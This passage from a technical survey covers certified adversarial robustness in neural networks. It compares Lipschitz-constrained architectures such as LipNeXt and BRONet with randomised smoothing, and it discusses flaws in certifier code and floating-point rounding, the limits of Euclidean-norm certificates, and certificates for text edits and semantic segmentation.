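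Hu and colleagues justify the shift with their theorem from the section on layers, which states that a one-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry. Their proof has a gap. They show that if the convolution preserves length, the squares of the entries sum to 1 and the entries themselves sum to 1 or −1, and they conclude that only one entry can be non-zero. But the kernel $(2, 2, -1)/3$ meets both conditions, and it preserves length on a ring of three pixels.

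A different argument proves the theorem when the picture is more than about twice as wide as the kernel. A convolution preserves length only if its kernel is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a one-dimensional kernel has more than one non-zero entry, we can shift a copy until its first non-zero entry lies over the original's last. No other non-zero entries overlap, so their inner product is the product of two non-zero numbers, and the kernel isn't perpendicular to the copy. A kernel that preserves length can therefore have only one non-zero entry. The same argument works in two dimensions if the entries are ordered row by row. A 16 × 16 grid is wide enough for a 3 × 3 kernel, so the gap doesn't affect LipNeXt's design.

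### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives clean accuracy and CRA on ImageNet, in per cent. The figures for the two distances come from separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters (billions) | Generated pictures | Clean / CRA at 36/255 | Clean / CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 0.1 | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | under 0.1 | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
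| BRONet | under 0.1 | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | under 0.1 | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The largest LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the BRONet trained on generated images, but its CRA at 36/255 is only 0.5 points higher. At radius 1, its CRA is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, though LiResNet is far smaller and is the only earlier deterministic result in that comparison.

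On CIFAR-10 with generated images, BRONet reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 78.3% CRA at 36/255. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% and 81.7%. Its clean accuracy is close to the 93.6% that Ganz and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-18. At 108/255, the two networks' CRAs are much closer, at 54.5% for BRONet and 55.8% for LipNeXt. As of late 2026, these appear to be the best published deterministic results at 36/255 on both datasets.

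LipNeXt is fast for its size. On eight H100 GPUs, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. Part of the speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, which raises a question about the certificates, discussed in the next section.

### Are the networks too small?

The theoretical case for larger networks rests on a *law of robustness* that Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Take $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters. If a function in the family fits the training labels more closely than their random noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of the order of

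$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the assumptions: the labels contain some noise, the parameters are bounded and affect the function smoothly, and the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. Isoperimetry means that every $L$-Lipschitz function is almost constant over most of the data. The probability that the function differs from its average by more than $t$ is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/2cL^2)$, for some constant $c$.

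The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are purely random, 0 or 1. An $L$-Lipschitz function that is almost constant can't often be near 0 and also often near 1, so one of the two events has a probability of only about $\exp(-d/L^2)$, ignoring constants. Roughly half of the $n$ examples require that rare event, so the chance that a given function fits all the labels is about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of about $\exp(p)$ functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to functions with several outputs, which classifiers need, and to other kinds of data.

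Fitting the labels with no limit on the slope takes about $n$ parameters, and a smooth fit takes about $d$ times as many. ImageNet has $n$ = 1.28 million training pictures of $d$ = 150,528 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 190 billion. The largest LipNeXt has about 1% as many parameters. But the law doesn't specify the constant factor, and real pictures vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The law also concerns fitting the noise in the training labels. It doesn't set a minimum size for a good classifier, because a classifier could ignore mislabelled training pictures and still do well on new ones.

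Experiments suggest that network size matters on ImageNet. On 400 of its classes, at radius 1, widening a 32-block LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised the CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. The wider network had 16 times as many parameters, so each doubling of the parameters added a little under 2 percentage points on average. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 blocks raised the CRA from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 blocks gave 26.8%. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 blocks was the best depth.

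On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy kept rising as Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt, but CRA eventually fell. They attribute the drop to overfitting on small datasets, which Prach and Lampert had also seen in 1-Lipschitz networks.

### Is there too little data?

Collecting more real pictures for CIFAR-10 is difficult, so researchers train a diffusion model on the existing ones and use it to generate millions more. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that adding the generated pictures raised a LOT network's CRA at 36/255 to 69.05%, 3.95 percentage points above the previous best. An experiment with SortNet in the same paper suggests that the extra pictures reduce overfitting. Removing dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%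 on the original data, but raised it slightly when generated pictures were added.

On CIFAR-10, adding generated training images raised CRA more than changing the network and loss did. Lai and colleagues report that four million generated images raised LiResNet's CRA from 69.8% to 78.1%. Replacing LiResNet with BRONet and its new loss added only 0.8 points without generated images and 0.2 points with them. On ImageNet, two million generated images raised BRONet's CRA by 3.1 points. LipNeXt has no published ImageNet result with generated images, although this looks like the obvious next step.

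Generated pictures raise CRA much less than real ones, however. Four million extra pictures make the CIFAR-10 training set 81 times as large, which is a little over six doublings. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of 5 points of CRA per doubling with real pictures, so six doublings would add about 30 points. LiResNet gained only 8.3 points, about as much as tripling the real data would add. This is a rough estimate because it compares different networks. The generated pictures probably help less because the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 real ones.

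Hu and colleagues introduced some outside information when they discarded the worst fifth of the generated pictures, because they used a classifier that others had pretrained on 940 million images. LipNeXt used the same generated data, so its best CIFAR-10 figures also benefit indirectly from those images.

With enough data, robust learning is possible in principle. Prach and Lampert proved that if inputs have $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust up to $\delta$ in the maximum norm, then comparing new inputs with $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ stored examples gives 99% robust accuracy at $\delta/2$. For $\delta = 0.1$ and only ten dimensions, that is 370 billion examples. Adversarial training seems to need similarly large amounts of data and computation. Brau and colleagues describe a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million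 generated images. The researchers who trained it estimated that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

### Is the architecture to blame?

The choice of 1-Lipschitz layer makes little difference by itself. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of convolution into the same design and trained the resulting networks with generated data. The CRAs on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, although memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for some kinds. LipNeXt changes more of the design, and with a similar number of parameters it beats BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet.

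None of these networks is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Transformers cut a picture into patches and represent each as a vector, called a token. An *attention* layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the usual form, the weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the layer's slope has no upper bound.

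An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Let them be $h$, $a$ and $-a$, and let the weight of token $x_j$ in the average for token $h$ be proportional to $e^{h x_j}$. When $h = 0$, all three weights are equal and the average is 0. For a small $h$, the weight of $a$ rises and that of $-a$ falls, and the average becomes approximately

$$\frac{1 + 2a^2}{3}\,h.$$

With $a = 10$, the output moves 67 times as far as the token, and this factor grows without limit as $a$ increases. If the tokens are bounded, so is the slope, but Luo and colleagues note that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens.

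*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot product with a squared distance, which gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant if two of its weight matrices are equal. *LipsFormer* (2023) points out that this restriction reduces accuracy and uses the cosine of the angle between tokens instead. It also scales down each residual block so that the bound for the whole network is at most $e^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest constant of any block. This is useful for stable training, but with $\kappa = 10$ the bound is about 22,000, which is far too large for certificates.

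Hu and colleagues put a Lipschitz form of attention into a network like LiResNet and got a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Mixing the patches with learned weights that are the same for every input gave up to 63.3%, and LiResNet itself reached 66.9%. They attribute attention's lower CRA to the loose Lipschitz bounds available for it.

Language models show the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of $10^{264}$. The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use the bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt moves information between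 pixels with fixed shifts instead of attention, so its success doesn't show whether attention would help a certified network if someone found a tight bound for it.

### Randomised smoothing at the same radius

Randomised smoothing certifies considerably more of ImageNet than any network in the table, and it too produces a Lipschitz function. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the underlying classifier picks a given class when we add normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$. Let $\Psi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. Then

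$$x \mapsto \sigma\,\Psi^{-1}(q(x))$$

is 1-Lipschitz, whatever the underlying classifier is.

To see this, write the noise as $\sigma z$ and let $h$ be 1 where the classifier picks the class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of $q$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(x+\sigma z)\,(u\cdot z)\right].$$

For a given $q$, the expectation is largest when $h$ is 1 exactly where $u \cdot z$ is largest, and it then equals $\varphi(\Psi^{-1}(q))$. By the chain rule, applying $\sigma\Psi^{-1}$ multiplies the slope by $\sigma/\varphi(\Psi^{-1}(q))$, so the new slope is at most 1.

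If the two most likely classes have probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$, the certified radius is half the difference between their 1-Lipschitz scores:

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(q_A) - \Psi^{-1}(q_B)\right).$$

Brau and colleagues point out that this is exactly the standard radius for smoothing. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used smoothing to certify 37% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 1 in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues raised this to 54% in 2022. LipNeXt reaches 22.4% at the same radius. The comparison favours smoothing in one respect, because Carlini and colleagues used a large classifier pretrained on more pictures and a diffusion model that removed the added noise.

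Nobody can compute $q$ exactly, so smoothing estimates it from repeated runs of the network. Certifying one picture with a 0.1% chance of error typically takes about 100,000 runs. Researchers therefore usually test only about 500 ImageNet pictures, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 4 percentage points either way. By contrast, Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation pictures with LiResNet in less than a minute.

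They also write that the number of runs grows exponentially as the error rate falls, which overstates the growth. If all $N$ runs agree, the guaranteed lower limit on $q$ at error rate $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/N}$. Keeping the same limit while reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes only twice as many runs. Increasing the radius $r$ takes many more, because the number of runs needed grows roughly as $\exp(r^2/2\sigma^2)$. With 100,000 unanimous runs and an error rate of 0.1%, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Increasing $\sigma$ allows a larger radius without more runs, but more noise makes the pictures harder to classify.

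The smoothing results also show that the Lipschitz constraint can't be what limits LipNeXt to 22.4% at radius 1, because the smoothed scores are themselves 1-Lipschitz and certify more than twice as many ImageNet pictures at that radius. Much better 1-Lipschitz functions exist, but the only known way to evaluate them is to run an unconstrained network thousands of times.

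## What a certificate leaves uncovered: arithmetic, other changes and wrong answers

The certified accuracies in the previous section rest on theorems about real numbers, but computers round most numbers, and the program that computes a certificate can also have bugs. Either problem can make the certified radius too large. Even a correct certificate covers only very small changes to a picture, and it doesn't show that the predicted class is right.

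### Estimating a norm from below or from above

GloRo networks and LiResNet estimate the spectral norms of their layers by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral norm is 2, and start from the vector $(1,1)$. $M$ stretches this vector by a factor of 1.581. One round of the iteration turns it towards $(4,1)$, which $M$ stretches by 1.955, and a second round turns it towards $(16,1)$, with a factor of 1.997.

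If we stop after one round, the estimate is 2.2% too low. Ten such layers in a row have a true constant of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but the product of the estimates is 817, so every certified radius is 25% too large. Starting from $(0,1)$ is worse, because the estimate stays at 1 however many rounds we run, but a random starting vector will almost never point exactly in such a direction.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. They replace $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares every singular value, and repeat this $k$ times. They then compute the Frobenius norm of the result and undo the squaring by taking $k$ square roots. In terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $M$, this gives

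$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,2^{k+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{k+1}} \ge \max_i \sigma_i.$$

For the matrix above, the bound is 2.236 before the first round, 2.031 after it and 2.001 after the second. Stopping early is safe because it makes the certified radii smaller than necessary. In the comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

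### A certifier with a proof about its code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output at a distance $\varepsilon$, the network assigns the same class to every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no uncontrolled rounding. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

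During this work they found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had published for GloRo networks. One affects layers with very small weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds a tiny constant to a vector's length before dividing the vector by it. If the vector is much shorter than that constant, the rescaled vector is too short and the estimated norm is too low.

To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour or its true Lipschitz constant. The GloRo code then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples within the radius the code had certified.

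Another flaw was that the code certified the output at every radius if all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The remaining flaw came from rounding. In a network with extremely small weights, rounding could turn the computed Lipschitz constant into zero, and the code then certified everything.

Someone could exploit these flaws to pass off a fragile network as robust, but the flaws seem to matter little for networks that nobody has tampered with. On an MNIST network trained by the GloRo method, the original code certified 95.76% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, and the verified program certified 95.74%. On CIFAR-10, the CRAs from the two programs differed by 0.22 percentage points.

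The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without constant terms. Its CIFAR-10 network has 57.7% clean accuracy and a CRA of 35.95% at a radius of about 36/255, far below the best convolutional networks. Computing that network's norms in exact fractions took 19 hours. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding inside the network

The proof in Dafny still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Rounding makes a network's computed scores change in small jumps, and these jumps don't shrink as two inputs get closer together. The network that runs on a computer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

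Lipschitz certificates are not always conservative enough to absorb such small errors. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates from the verified program for all three of its image networks. The radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search of the test images at the usual test radii found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the networks to make the rounding errors larger. The altered MNIST network adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancels this in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125, and doing the same to 0.02 gives 0.

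The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates were false, which was 7.9% of those issued.

The remedy is to demand a larger margin. Let $L$ bound how fast the gap between the top score and a rival can change. Let $E_0$ bound the rounding error in this gap at the original picture, and $E_\varepsilon$ the error at any picture within $\varepsilon$. Murray's certifier requires

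$$\text{computed gap} > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon$$

for every rival. The Lipschitz bound applies only to exact scores, so the argument has to pass from the computed gap at the original picture to the exact one, and later from the exact gap at the altered picture back to the computed one. Each step uses up one of the two allowances.

The extra caution reduced CRA only from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. The allowances grow with the image's norm, which on CIFAR-10 is about 200 times the test radius. Comparing the network's computations with a 64-bit run gives tighter allowances and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. The new certifier certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii, as it should. It also certified nothing for any network run with 16-bit numbers.

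The 16-bit result matters for LipNeXt because Hu and colleagues trained it in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more coarsely than the one Murray tested. In the main text of their paper, they don't analyze rounding or state the precision used for certification. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

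Two checks would settle the matter. The first is to compute upper bounds on the norms of the finished matrices in high precision. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times. If each matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound for the network would be 1.10 and the certified radii would shrink by 9%. The CRA of the largest CIFAR-10 network falls from 81.7% at 36/255 to 68.6% at 72/255, so this correction would lower its CRA at 36/255 by a little over one percentage point.

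The other check concerns rounding in the scores. In bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, while a margin of only 0.2 is enough to certify a picture at 36/255. Computing the scores with 32-bit numbers would largely remove this rounding error, but the certificates would then apply only if the network also runs in that precision when people use it.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

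Even when the arithmetic is sound, a certified prediction can be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate then proves only that the prediction stays wrong within the radius.

CRA doesn't show how many certified predictions are wrong, because it counts only correct ones. Computing it requires knowing the right answers, but someone who uses the network on a new picture sees the certificate and doesn't know the right answer. The verified program certified 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correct, so about 22% of the certified predictions were wrong. That share was about 24% on a particle-physics dataset that Murray used and less than half a per cent on MNIST.

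A certificate can still be some evidence that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, 78% of the certified predictions were right, compared with 58% of all predictions. Pictures with a large margin tend to be the easy ones. But this is a statistical pattern on test data, and it could change with different kinds of pictures.

### How little a Euclidean distance covers

ImageNet classifiers commonly use colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which consist of 150,528 numbers. Changing each number by a single brightness level out of 255 is invisible to people, but the norm of the change is

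$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

Changing every number in the picture by one level moves it almost 11 times the usual test distance of 36/255. A certificate at that test distance covers an equal change to every number only if that change is less than a tenth of a level. If the numbers can change only by whole levels, it covers changes to at most 1,296 of them, or 0.9%. Even a radius of 1 is too small to cover a one-level change to every number.

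Everyday changes are much larger. Brightening the picture by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change with a norm of 3.9. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 672 numbers from one extreme to the other. That change has a norm of 26, more than 180 times the usual test distance. A slight rotation also moves edges, and fog or snow changes most of the picture.

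Certificates at these radii therefore don't cover shifts, rotations or weather. The network may still handle these well, since it can learn to do so from varied training pictures, but each kind of change needs a separate test. A small black mark on a face has a much smaller norm than a one-pixel shift, but people notice the mark far more easily.

### When the class ought to change

A large certified radius can be harmful when a small change to the input alters the true class, because the prediction should then change too. Suppose two greyscale medical scans are identical except that the first shows no abnormality and the second has a faint spot of 5 × 5 pixels, each darker by 0.02. The Euclidean distance between them is $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$. If a network labels the first scan healthy with a certified radius of 0.141, the certificate guarantees that it also labels the second one healthy,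 which is wrong if the spot is a tumour.

A correct classifier's certified radius at an input can't exceed the distance to the nearest input whose true class is different. That distance varies from picture to picture, but CRA uses the same radius for all. A radius of 36/255 is very unlikely to be too large for photographs of dogs and ships, but it could be too large for tasks where the class depends on a small, faint detail. Training for larger radii makes the problem worse.

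### Counting edits to a text

The Euclidean norm doesn't suit text, because one can't change a letter by 0.01. A common alternative is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Comparing texts position by position would work badly, since deleting the first letter shifts all the others.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this distance for text classifiers. Brau and colleagues explain that the method extends the distance to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant. One forward pass then gives a certified radius as a number of edits. For example, if a single edit can reduce the margin by at most 0.5, a margin of 1.8 certifies the prediction against any three edits.

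Randomised smoothing can also certify against edits to a sequence. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each element with probability $p$, classifies many of the shortened copies and takes a vote. If an attacker makes $r$ edits, the deletions remove all traces of them with probability at least $p^r$. A class that wins a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original therefore keeps at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.99$, the class is guaranteed at least 52% of the votes after six edits, but less than half after seven. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies a similar method to text classification. Like other smoothing certificates, these hold only with high probability.

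One edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "The water is now safe" and "The water is not safe" differ by one letter. Suppose a classifier has to tell them apart. If it has a certified radius of one edit at either sentence, it gives both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

### Sharing one budget among many pixels

In *semantic segmentation*, a network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. One could compute a certified radius for each pixel separately, but the limit on the attacker's perturbation applies to the whole image, and making the network misclassify many pixels takes a larger perturbation than making it misclassify one.

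Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, take this into account. Let $R_i$ be the certified radius of pixel $i$ in the Euclidean norm. To change that pixel's class in an $L$-Lipschitz network, an attacker must move its scores by at least $LR_i$. Different pixels have separate scores, so the squares of these movements add up, and the total movement can't exceed $L\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore change a set of pixels only if

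$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where the sum runs over the pixels in that set. To find the largest possible number, one sorts the pixels by radius and counts from the smallest upwards until the budget runs out.

Suppose the network labels 10,000 pixels correctly, each with a radius of 0.05, and the attacker may make a change of norm 0.5. Separate certificates would guarantee nothing, since every radius is smaller than 0.5. The shared budget allows at most $0.5^2/0.05^2 = 100$ errors, so at least 99% of the pixels stay correct. The attacker would need a change of norm at least $0.05\sqrt{5{,}000} \approx 3.5$ to make half of the pixels wrong. The same calculation works for a subset of pixels, such as those that show pedestrians.

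Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz-constrained segmentation network that certifies a 1024 × 1024 street image in under 0.1 seconds. On an A100 GPU, this was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable certificates. They cite a more elaborate smoothing method that needed 153,600 runs of the network and about 20 minutes per image.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can move the scores in any direction, including directions that no change to the picture would produce. It also has the limits of the Euclidean norm, which are more severe for larger pictures. For example, a one-level change to every number in a 1024 × 1024 colour picture has a norm of about 7.
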